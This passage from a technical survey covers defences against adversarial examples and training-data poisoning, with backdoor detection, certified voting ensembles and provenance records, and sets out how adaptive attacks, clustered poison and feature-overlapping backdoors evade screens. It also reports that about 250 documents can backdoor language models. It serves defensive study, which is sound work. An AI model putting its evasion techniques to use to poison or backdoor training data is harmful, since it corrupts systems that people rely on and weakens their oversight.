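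*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network on attacks designed to fool both it and the original classifier. At deployment, the filter flags an image if the second network gives the classifier's label a probability below a threshold, which is set separately for each class to flag about 5% of normal images. The last column shows how many of the attacks that fooled the classifier also passed the filter.

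| Data and limit on the change | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 0.79 | 39% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 3.0 | 0.65 | 3% | 96% |
| SVHN, 8/255 per number | 0.81 | 42% | 57% |
| SVHN, Euclidean distance 3.0 | 0.72 | 2% | 95% |
| STL-10, 8/255 per number | 0.80 | 47% | 51% |
| STL-10, Euclidean distance 3.0 | 0.88 | 62% | 38% |

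The filter was trained only on attacks with the per-number limit. On CIFAR-10, it caught 3% of attacks with the Euclidean limit while flagging 5% of normal images. At that threshold, it was less likely to flag an attacked image than a normal one, which the AUROC of 0.65 does not show.

Image size may partly explain why STL-10 differs. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows a larger change than the filter trained on. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, and at full size the same change to every value gives a distance of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is stricter than the training limit.

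Tramèr's test gives no reason to doubt these results. If every attack fooled the classifier, the CIFAR-10 figures for 8/255 would imply a robust accuracy of about 30% at 4/255, well below the 79% that a robust classifier had already reached at that distance. This makes the modest result more believable, but the filter misses over half of the attacks, so it offers weak protection on its own.

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about detecting attempts to make a multimodal model produce harmful answers. Its detector, FlowGuard, compares the model's predictions with and without the picture or the text. Attacks that succeeded 94.5% of the time changed these predictions enough for FlowGuard to detect them, and the researchers argue that stealthier attacks are less effective. Their attacker knew how the detector worked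 but could not compute gradients, the directions in which small changes help most, through its final decision rule. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout is a reason to wait for other attacks before accepting that conclusion.

The main evaluation of *VALD* (2026), another detector for vision-language models, uses three published attacks in their standard set-ups. This measures protection against an attacker who is unaware of the filter.

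Out-of-distribution detectors face a wider range of attacks, because an attacker can alter an unfamiliar image until it looks normal, or alter normal images until they raise so many alarms that staff stop responding. *HALO* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example to show why training the classifier to resist altered normal images is not enough. A perfect robust solution exists in the example, but the model can learn it only if it is trained on attacks on both outliers and normal data.

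Even detectors trained to resist attacks lose much of their accuracy. *RODEO* (2025) treats one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the others as anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.87 without an attack, 0.86 against an attacker without access to the detector, and 0.69 against the strongest attack with full access. With cats as the normal class, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.54, barely above chance.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises other studies for testing only one type of attack and reports the average over five attacks and the unattacked case. Testing more attacks is an improvement, but an attacker would use whichever one works best, so the lowest of the six results matters more than their average.

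As of 2026, detectors can recognise many known attacks very well, and some stay usefully accurate when the attacker adapts. Well-informed attackers still get past most of the uncertified detectors described here, and the more optimistic claims need independent tests. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) judge that proposed defences either break quickly under adaptive attacks or cover only a narrow set of attacks, and they do not expect this to change soon.

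### Checking a claimed result

Anyone judging a claim that a filter withstands attack can go through the following points:

1. **Find out what the attacker knew.** A result for an attacker unaware of the filter says nothing about one who has a copy. If the defence depends on a secret, look for the result after the secret leaks.
2. **Check that the attack targeted the whole system.** Each adversarial image should fool the model and pass the filter at the deployed threshold. Attacks on the model alone do not count as adaptive.
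3. **Look for signs that the attack was too weak.** Detection should get worse as the limit on changes grows, as the tests in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) can reveal by covering a range of limits. If detection is still good when the limit allows one genuine image to become another, the attack has failed.
4. **Ask what the evaluators tried after an attack failed.** This matters most for filters that use randomness or a decision rule without useful gradients.
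5. **Read the detection rate at a low false positive rate.** Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the rate at 1% false positives. The second network above caught 22% of per-number attacks on CIFAR-10 at that setting, despite an AUROC of 0.79.
6. **Compare several kinds of change and take the worst.** The limits should include a Euclidean one as well as a per-number one, and patches if an attacker could place a sticker in the scene.
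7. **Apply Tramèr's test.** Add the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classification error, subtract the sum from 100%, and compare the result with the best robust classifier at half the distance. A much higher figure needs an explanation.
8. **Look for results beyond MNIST, and for published code.** Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested came without code, so they had to rebuild those before they could attack them.
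9. **Count attempts as well as images.** A pass rate of 5% per image may be tolerable if an attacker gets one try, but not if the attacker can keep submitting variants.

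## Screening training data for poisoned examples

An attacker who can add examples to the training data influences both the model and the detector that screens them. Suppose the clean images of one class are Gaussian points in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$ from their mean. The attacker adds poisoned points until they make up a share $e$ of the class, and puts them all in one direction from the mean, at that same distance. A detector that flags points far from the mean has no reason to flag any of them, yet together they move the mean by

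$$e\sqrt d,$$

which is 1.66 standard deviations for $e=3\%$. The poisoned points even look slightly more normal than the clean ones, because they have pulled the mean towards themselves and now lie only 53.8 from it.

Poisoned examples that shift a class mean by 1.66 standard deviations can greatly increase a classifier's error. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearer of two class means, 4 standard deviations apart, misclassifies 2.3% of each class. If the poison pulls one mean toward the other by 1.66 standard deviations, the boundary moves by half that amount, and the error on the other class rises to 12%.

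The shift grows with dimension, but so does the evidence of it, because the variance of the whole data set along the direction of the poison rises from 1 to $(1-e)+e(1-e)d$.

| Dimension | Shift of the mean, 3% poison | Variance in the poisoned direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 3.9 |
| 3,072 | 1.66 | 90 |
| 150,528 | 11.6 | 4,381 |

A detector that scores points one at a time by their distance misses an attack that would be obvious from the variance in the right direction. That direction is easy to find because it is the one in which the data vary most.

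### Removing points until no direction varies too much

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) turned this observation into an algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Their filter estimates the mean of clean data when an attacker controls a small share of the points. In its simplest form, for clean data with variance 1 in every direction, it repeats these steps:

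1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction, remove the points that lie farther out than clean data would, and start again.

The stopping rule works because poison can't move the mean far without adding variance. Suppose the average poisoned point is a distance $a$ from the clean mean. The variance along that line is then at least $(1-e)+e(1-e)a^2$. If the filter stops when no direction has a variance above $\lambda$, the remaining shift $ea$ is at most

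$$\sqrt{\frac{e(\lambda-1+e)}{1-e}}.$$

For $e=3\%$ and $\lambda=2$, the formula gives 0.18. It does not depend on the number of dimensions $d$, whereas the error of simpler remedies, such as discarding distant points or taking the median of each coordinate, can grow as $e\sqrt d$.

With a stricter stopping rule, the error for Gaussian data is at most a constant times $e\sqrt{\log(1/e)}$, where $e$ is the fraction of poisoned examples. If the defender knows only that the variance of clean data is bounded, the guarantee from later work is an error of order $\sqrt e$. For 3% poison, these bounds are 0.06 and 0.17 before multiplying by the constants.

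The guarantees depend on assumptions that images often violate. The defender has to know roughly how clean data vary, since otherwise a variance of 90 could be ordinary. In photographs, differences in overall brightness produce a large variance without any attack. The defender also needs an upper limit on $e$ and a lot of data. The Gaussian guarantee requires on the order of $d/e^2$ points, or about 3.4 million at 3,072 dimensions and 3% poison. With only the 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class, the largest variance of clean Gaussian data would reach about 3.2 by chance, so a filter with $\lambda=2$ would keep deleting clean points.

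Without such assumptions the problem is much harder. In *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) consider a defender who knows how many examples are poisoned and looks for the ones whose removal leaves the best-separated data. They prove that solving this exactly is NP-complete even for a very simple linear classifier, so no known method is fast in every case.

The filter also protects only an average. To protect a model, Diakonikolas and colleagues later applied it to gradients, the changes each training example would make to the model's parameters. On a spam dataset with 1% of the examples poisoned, their method, Sever, had a test error of 7.4%, while the alternatives they tried had 13.4% to 20.5%. Without poison, the error was 3%.

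### Two image sets that held and a text set that did not

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that whether a distance test fails badly in thousands of dimensions depends on the data, although the worked case suggests that it always should. They studied linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Their attacker knows the defence and the clean data, and can add examples but not change existing ones.

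Their defence combines two tests. The sphere test discards an example of class $y$ if it lies too far from the class mean $\mu_y$. The slab test looks only along the line between the two class means, and keeps an example if

$$\left|(x-\mu_y)^\top(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\right|\le s_y,$$

where $\mu_{-y}$ is the mean of the other class and $s_y$ a threshold. The slab test therefore ignores the many directions in which the classes do not differ. In the first experiments the defender was an "oracle" that knew the true class means, which no real defender does.

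| Data | Dimension | Error without poison | Oracle defence | Defence fitted to poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (digits 1 and 7) | 784 | 1% | at most 4%, with 30% poison | 40%, with 30% poison |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 2,048 | 1% | at most 4%, with 30% poison | 22%, with 30% poison |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 89,527 | 12% | 23%, with 3% poison | not tested |

The percentages here give the poison as a share of the clean data. Dogfish uses feature vectors from a pretrained network, not pixels.

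The 4% is the worst result of the attacks they tried, so a better attack might do more. To cover attacks nobody has thought of, they also computed a ceiling. For any model $\theta$, let

$$U(\theta)=\text{average loss on clean data}+e\times\text{largest loss on any example that passes the tests}.$$

The defender chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so for any $\theta$, no set of poisoned examples can push that loss above $U(\theta)$. The smallest value of $U$ therefore limits the damage. This gives upper bounds of 7% error for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The bounds are approximate because they assume that training loss predicts test loss and that discarding some clean examples does little harm. They also require a loss function without local minima, so they don't extend to deep networks.

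Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness of IMDB to its many irrelevant features. Each dimension of a review records a word, and most words are of little use for telling whether the review is favourable. Every such word gives the attacker another direction within the sphere but adds little to the separation between the classes. In MNIST-1-7, the classes are far apart compared with the room the tests leave for poisoned examples, so an example that passes can't move the boundary far.

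The explanation is plausible, but four data sets are too few to isolate the cause. The fourth, the Enron e-mails, has 5,166 dimensions, only two and a half times as many as Dogfish, yet it was also much easier to attack than the image sets. This suggests that the number of dimensions matters less than how well they separate the classes. IMDB is also harder to classify than the image sets, even without an attack.

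Ding and colleagues argue that intrinsic dimension is what gives the attacker room. They analyse DBSCAN, a method that groups points in dense regions, and have the defender keep only the largest group. If every poisoned point lies at least $\delta$ from the region of clean data, and that region is $\Delta$ across, the number of clean points that guarantees perfect screening grows at least as fast as

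$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)^{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is a measure of intrinsic dimension. The number needed therefore grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension, as it did for Garov and Chaudhuri's distance rule. Ding and colleagues consider the bound too pessimistic in practice. In tests on synthetic data, accuracy under attack fell much more when they made the underlying surfaces more complicated than when they only added coordinates. The degree of a polynomial served as a rough stand-in for intrinsic dimension, however, so the experiment does not measure the effect of intrinsic dimension directly.

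The last column of the table is closer to what a real defender would see. When the defender estimated the class means from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift those means and rotate the slab until points far outside the clean region passed. The digits and the dogs and fish were still safe with 5% poison or less, but at 30%, the error on the digits was ten times the worst result against the oracle. A defender who has a separate clean set can avoid this by estimating the means from it.

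### Examples that look normal because they have company

In their 2018 study, Koh and colleagues asked whether one set of poisoned examples could get past many detectors. They used five, all fitted to the poisoned data set:

- distance from the class mean,
- position along the line between the class means (the slab test),
- the loss of a model trained on all the data,
- the part of an example outside the main directions of the data,
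- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker could add 3% poisoned data (about 124 e-mails for Enron), and the defender discarded 5% of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the error against all five defences. The new attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. None of the older attacks tested could evade the defences, so a defender who had tried only those would have concluded that screening works.

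The last three detectors in the list adapt closely to the data, so a tight group of poisoned examples can change what they classify as normal. If six poisoned examples lie close together, each has five near neighbours, so all of them pass the neighbour test however far they are from the clean data. A model trained on the group learns to fit it, so those examples also have low loss. The two tests based on class means are harder to distort with 3% poison, but because they change so little, the attacker can predict which examples will pass and choose the most harmful ones.

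In theory, an attacker can group poisoned examples together without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, copies of just two distinct examples, one from each class, can have the same effect on the model as any scattered set of poisoned examples. The theorem assumes that the screen's limits stay fixed and enclose a convex region. Deleting exact duplicates is not an adequate defense because near-duplicates have almost the same effect.

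Stronger regularization, which stops a model from following individual examples too closely, can increase the harm from poisoned data, because a model that is less able to fit the few poisoned examples fits the clean ones less well.

Ding and colleagues tested one of these attacks on their synthetic data and measured how well the screens detected the poison. The loss and nearest-neighbour tests had F1 scores below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 is high only if a screen finds most of the poison and removes little else. DBSCAN did better than the tests based on class means, but its guarantee holds only if there is a gap between poison and clean data, and an attacker can avoid leaving one.

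The large increases in error reported here are for text and linear models. A person might have noticed the poisoned e-mails by reading them, since a list of word counts need not correspond to a sensible sentence. Attacks on image models can pass even a visual check.

### Slightly altered images with correct labels

An attacker may want only one particular image misclassified, for instance a piece of luggage that a security scanner should reject. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) showed that slight changes to a small share of the training images can achieve this in deep networks trained from scratch. The altered images keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, the chosen image got the attacker's label 90% of the time. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels worked 80% of the time. Accuracy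 on other CIFAR-10 images changed by only about 0.1 percentage points, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack.

They then screened one poisoned class of CIFAR-10 for outliers. The class has 5,000 images, and by their figures 2,000 of them were poisoned.

| Share of the class removed | Poisoned images removed | Expected from random removal | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 200 | 252 |
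| 20% | 467 | 400 | 533 |

The screen did slightly better than chance. It discarded a fifth of the class but left 1,533 poisoned images, three times as many as the attack with 1% poison had used. Removing images at random is no defence either. In five ImageNet runs, the attack still succeeded every time after the researchers deleted half of the training data, and in three of the five after they deleted 70%.

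A year earlier, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had reported nearly perfect screening in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their method finds an image's nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the image if its label is not the most common one among them. Two older attacks are easy for it to detect because they alter images of, say, frogs until their features lie among those of airplanes, so the frog label differs from the labels around it.

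| Screen | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class mean | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

Screening by distance from the class mean found half of the poisoned examples in one attack and nearly all of them in the other, which shows how much a screen's performance depends on the attack.

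Deep k-NN must compare each image with enough neighbours that poisoned images can't outvote the rest. Peri and colleagues recommend using between one and two times the number of images in a class. With many more, the vote includes other classes and the screen discards too many clean images. The screen also became less reliable when the class surrounding the poisoned images had under 70% as many images as the others, because there were too few neighbours with the right label. Duplicating images in the smaller class until the classes were equal in size fixed this.

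Two differences explain most of the contrast with *Witches' Brew*. The network that computed the features for Deep k-NN had already trained on clean images, so the poison had not influenced it. The newer attack also works through the combined effect of many images on training, rather than by placing images among those of another class, and the features of its images were distributed much like those of clean ones. Peri and colleagues had warned that their screen might be less effective against such an attack.

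In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) compared several defences on 100 sets of poisoned CIFAR-10 images made with the *Witches' Brew* attack, which changed pixel values by at most 8 levels. They trained networks for 40 passes over the data, and for 200 where the defence was fast enough.

| Defence | Attack success, 40 passes | Accuracy | Attack success, 200 passes | Accuracy |
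|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |

Deep k-NN, which had removed all but one poisoned image in the older tests, lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 percentage points. EPIC, the method Yang and colleagues propose, does much better. It compares gradients instead of features, and repeatedly drops images whose gradient is unlike that of any other image in their class. It also raised the ordinary error rate from 5% to 7.5% after 200 passes. With changes of up to 16 levels, a setting of EPIC that drops more images lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to zero in 20 tests, with 89% accuracy.

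EPIC works because the attack depends on few of the poisoned images. In the example that Yang and colleagues analysed, about 8% of them were enough to make the attack succeed in a network trained from scratch. The rest were harmless on their own. A screen can therefore remove most of the poisoned images without stopping the attack, or stop it by removing only a few. To learn whether the attack still works, the defender has to train a model on the remaining data.

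It is still unclear how well EPIC works against an attacker who knows about it. EPIC looks for isolated examples, and Koh's work on linear models has shown that grouped examples easily get past this kind of test. Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker would need to produce groups of images with similar gradients. They expect this to take a lot of resources and weaken the attack, but they did not try it.

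### Backdoors and the direction they share

In a backdoor attack, the poisoned images contain a trigger, such as a small patch, and carry the label the attacker wants. The trained model works normally except on inputs that contain the trigger. Because the network learns the same association from all the poisoned images, their features should share something that other images with that label lack.

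*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) uses a single step of the filter described earlier to find this common part. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and computes the feature vectors of all images with a given label. The defender then finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, scores each image by its squared distance from their mean along that direction, discards the highest-scoring images and trains again. In most tests on CIFAR-10, few or no poisoned images remained.

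Features work better than pixels for detecting poisoned images, for the same reason they do with unfamiliar objects. A patch changes few pixels and adds little to the variance of an image, but it has a large effect on the features of a network that relies on it. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor this way only after the network has learned it.

The method assumes that the poison causes the largest variation in the class. Suppose the features of normal images have a variance of 20 in one direction, perhaps because the objects appear from different angles, and 1 in all others. A share of 5% poison, shifted by 10 in one of the other directions, raises the variance there to

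$$1+0.05\times0.95\times10^2=5.75.$$

The direction of greatest variation is still the natural one, so the defender would discard objects photographed from unusual angles and keep the poison.

Rescaling each direction by its own spread can solve this only if the poison doesn't contribute to the estimate of that spread. If the defender estimates the covariance directly from the poisoned data, rescaling turns both 20 and 5.75 into 1, and the signal disappears. The defender therefore has to use data that include the poison to estimate how the clean images vary. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) do this with robust statistics in *SPECTRE*, and report that it removed backdoors in cases where earlier methods could not detect the poisoned images.

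Attackers can also try to avoid leaving a shared direction. Activation clustering, another early defence, splits the features of each class into groups and discards a group that looks suspicious. Peri and colleagues note that it does much worse when the poisoned images have no uniform trigger. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes backdoors designed to make the features of poisoned and clean images overlap, and shows that they evade several defences that depend on those features being separate.

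EPIC has had some success against a backdoor whose trigger is not visible in the training images. In 20 tests by Yang and colleagues, it cut the model's error rate on test images containing the trigger from 79% to 12%. It also lowered accuracy on normal images from 94% to 88%, doubling the error rate on those images.

### A fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing dataset

Most of these experiments poison between 1% and 30% of the training data, but some attacks need far less. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied models that learn from images and their captions. They planted a backdoor with 300 poisoned examples among 3 million, and made a model misclassify one chosen image with as few as three.

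Work on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs may hardly depend on the size of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor was simple, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the result may not carry over to images. If it does, an attack needs a smaller share of poisoned examples as datasets grow, which weakens the spectral signal.

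Suppose $n$ images have $d$ features each, with variance 1 in every direction, and $m$ poisoned images share a shift of $\delta$ in one direction. They add about $m\delta^2/n$ to the variance there. Even without poison, the largest variance in the sample is about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, as in the earlier covariance estimates. Random matrix theory shows that the direction of greatest variation reveals the poison only if

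$$m\,\delta^2>\sqrt{nd}.$$

For a million images with 1,000 features, chance alone produces a largest variance of about 1.06. The table shows how much variance poisoned images add if they are shifted by 10 standard deviations.

| Poisoned images | Share of the data | Variance in their direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3% | 3.91 |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| 250 | 0.025% | 1.025 |

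The detection limit is about 320 poisoned images, so 250 would go unnoticed. With a hundred times as much clean data, the limit rises tenfold, to about 3,200. More clean data makes the estimate of normal variation more accurate, but it shrinks the poisoned share of the dataset faster than it improves the estimate. A larger dataset therefore favours the attacker if the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly the same at every size.

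The three poisoned examples in Carlini and Terzis's test are far below any such limit. With 1,024 features and 3 million images, they would have to shift by about 136 standard deviations, over four times the typical length of a feature vector, to affect the direction of greatest variation. The 300 backdoor examples would have to shift by about 14 standard deviations, which is possible but large.

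Screening smaller groups helps because poisoned images make up a larger share of the group that contains them. With 512 features and a shift of 10, the detection limit for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is about 51 poisoned images. If the poisoned images all carry the same label and the defender screens each class separately, the limit falls to 16. Images with free-form captions have no classes to screen by, but the defender could group them by source or contributor.

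The guarantees of robust statistics don't help when so few examples are poisoned. In the example with 250 poisoned images among a million, the poison shifts the mean by 0.0025 standard deviations, well within any bound the filter offers. The filter limits how far poison can shift an average, but a backdoor can work without shifting one noticeably.

A defender can find where a screen stops working by planting different numbers of harmless backdoor examples in a copy of the data, running the screen, and training a model on what remains. If 250 test examples survive and the backdoor works, the screen can't be relied on against an attacker who can add 250. A screen that removes every test example has been shown to work only against that trigger, and an attacker who knows the screen can choose another.

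## Deciding what a defence may rely on

A flag from a detector is usually worth investigating, but it is harder to decide what the rest of the system may assume about an image that the detector passes. If the detector is the main safeguard against some kind of anomaly, the system acts on every image that passes without checking for that anomaly again. If it is one layer among several, it lowers the risk, but the system must stay acceptably safe when the detector misses an anomaly. If it is only a source of alerts, staff investigate the flags and conclude nothing from a pass.

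The table applies the evidence so far. A defender's own measurements can change any row.

| Kind of anomaly | Role of the detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault across the whole picture, fixed camera | Main safeguard | Each added pixel helps, and last year's detection rate still applies |
| Small product defect, steady lighting | Main safeguard | Normal images vary little |
| Small defect, changing light or varied products | One layer | The best methods mark defects poorly on MVTec AD 2 |
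| Object unlike the training data | One layer | Large encoders catch most, but some kinds still get through |
| Object close to the training data | Source of alerts | Misses can reach about half at 5% false positives |
| Adversarial example, attacker unaware of the filter | One layer | Detection is often good until the attacker adapts |
| Adversarial example, attacker who adapts | Source of alerts | Most uncertified filters fail |
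| Many poisoned images with a shared trigger | One layer | Their features often share a direction |
| Few poisoned images, or ones designed to pass | Source of alerts | Screens can do little better than chance |

A system worth attacking should plan for an attacker who adapts.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives similar guidance. It cites Tramèr's reduction and treats detecting adversarial examples as no easier than building a model that resists them. It names three resilient mitigations: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically but does not yet scale well. NIST rates sanitization as more effective against poisoning when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and less effective when the attack is stealthy.

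### Models that resist small changes

Adversarial training makes the model itself resist altered images, so nothing has to detect them. At each step, the training program searches for the change $\delta$ within the limit $e$ that most increases the loss, then updates the model on the altered image with its correct label:

$$\min_\theta\; E\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le e}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

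*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Its accuracy falls to 75.3% when a standard set of four attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Some of the gap on unaltered images comes from the design of the networks. The robust CIFAR-10 models at that limit averaged 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary network, but 7.6 below ordinary networks of the same or a related design. The 75.3% is measured rather than proven, so another attack within the same limit might lower it. It also doesn't cover stickers or larger changes.

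Randomized smoothing does give a proof, or at least a statistical guarantee. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance can alter the answer. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is 0.58.

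*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that plain smoothing on MNIST with $\sigma=0.25$ correctly classified and certified 93.8% of digits at a distance of 0.25. This share fell to 69.0% at 0.75 and to zero at 1.00. The drop to zero is probably due to the finite number of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, they support a $p$ of only about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits $R$ to 0.95.

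High dimension weakens this guarantee. A Euclidean distance of 0.95, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 4 levels out of 255, but spread over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by less than one level. Larger images often tolerate more noise, which partly offsets this.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from ImageNet images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. Using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. Smoothing also multiplies the computation because each certificate requires many classifications.

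### Training many models and letting them vote

A defender can also limit how much any poisoned example can do, without finding it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each image into a number, to split the training data into $k$ separate parts. They train one model on each part and let the models vote. A poisoned image affects only the part it lands in, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer cannot change until the attacker has added or removed more than

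$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

images, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 38 of 50 models see a stop sign and 9 see a speed limit. Then $\rho=14$, because 14 switched votes would still leave the stop sign ahead by 24 to 23. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned images look like, but it covers only a small number of changes to the training set. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine insertions or removals on CIFAR-10, 20 on a set of German traffic signs, and over 500 on MNIST. The *Witches' Brew* attack altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 500 removals and 500 insertions.

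In practice, a vote may resist more poisoning than its certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a language model after an attacker poisoned 10% of the data about which answers people prefer. In one setting, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20 models. A vote of 20 can certify robustness to at most ten changes, so this result is evidence about only one attack, and it may not carry over to images.

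The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. Computing time is less of an obstacle. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made the networks narrower as they used more of them. With 16 models on small ImageNet images, training took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

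Later work improves the guarantee in several ways:

- *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains the models on overlapping subsets, with a limit on how many models each example can reach.
- Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one wrong label can always turn a model. For very wide networks on CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. Using more models is therefore not always better, at least when the attacker can change only labels.
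- Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets with noise. Their certificates jointly limit the number of altered examples, the size of each change and the trigger at deployment, though their attacker cannot add or remove examples.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the most data-efficient models, so further progress would have to come mostly from models that learn from fewer examples.

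### Controlling where the data come from

A defence can use an image's source when its pixels are uninformative. NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and suggests access controls, data validation, and records of origin and integrity. To keep a simple record, the defender stores each image's source and date with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint shows that the file has not changed since collection, but not that it was harmless when it arrived.

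Records of origin also help after an attack. NIST describes forensic methods that trace a detected attack back to the training examples that caused it, and a record of sources then lets the defender remove all other data from the same source. In the real incidents NIST lists, such as mass e-mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, attackers relied on a deployed model continuing to learn from new data. Holding new data back for review reduces the opportunity for such attacks but leaves the model less up to date.

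A vote among models can be much stronger if the hash assigns each image by the website that supplied it instead of by the image itself, because everything from one website goes to the same model. A certificate of 14 then covers 14 hostile websites, however many images each one supplies. This only helps if websites are harder to obtain than images, so a defender should not count free accounts as separate sources.

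### Testing batches and watching queries

A shift too small to notice in one image can be obvious in the average of many. Suppose a failing camera raises the anomaly score by 0.3 standard deviations. The average of $N$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, so a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1% detects the fault with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(0.3\sqrt N-3.09\right).$$

| Images in the batch | Probability of detection |
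|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 6% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 400 | 99.8% |

Scores for images from one camera are rarely independent, because the images share lighting and subjects. If the correlation between any two scores in a batch is just 0.01, detection never rises above 46%, however large the batch. A defender who ignores the correlation would also get false alarms in about 8% of batches of 400, instead of the intended 0.1%. The defender can avoid these extra false alarms by setting the threshold from the averages of real past batches.

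Batch tests suit faults that persist. If only one image in 100 comes from an attacker, and those images score 2 standard deviations above normal, the batch average rises by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting this 95% of the time takes about 56,000 images, and the test doesn't identify which ones are the attacker's. It also raises an alarm only after the system has processed the whole batch.

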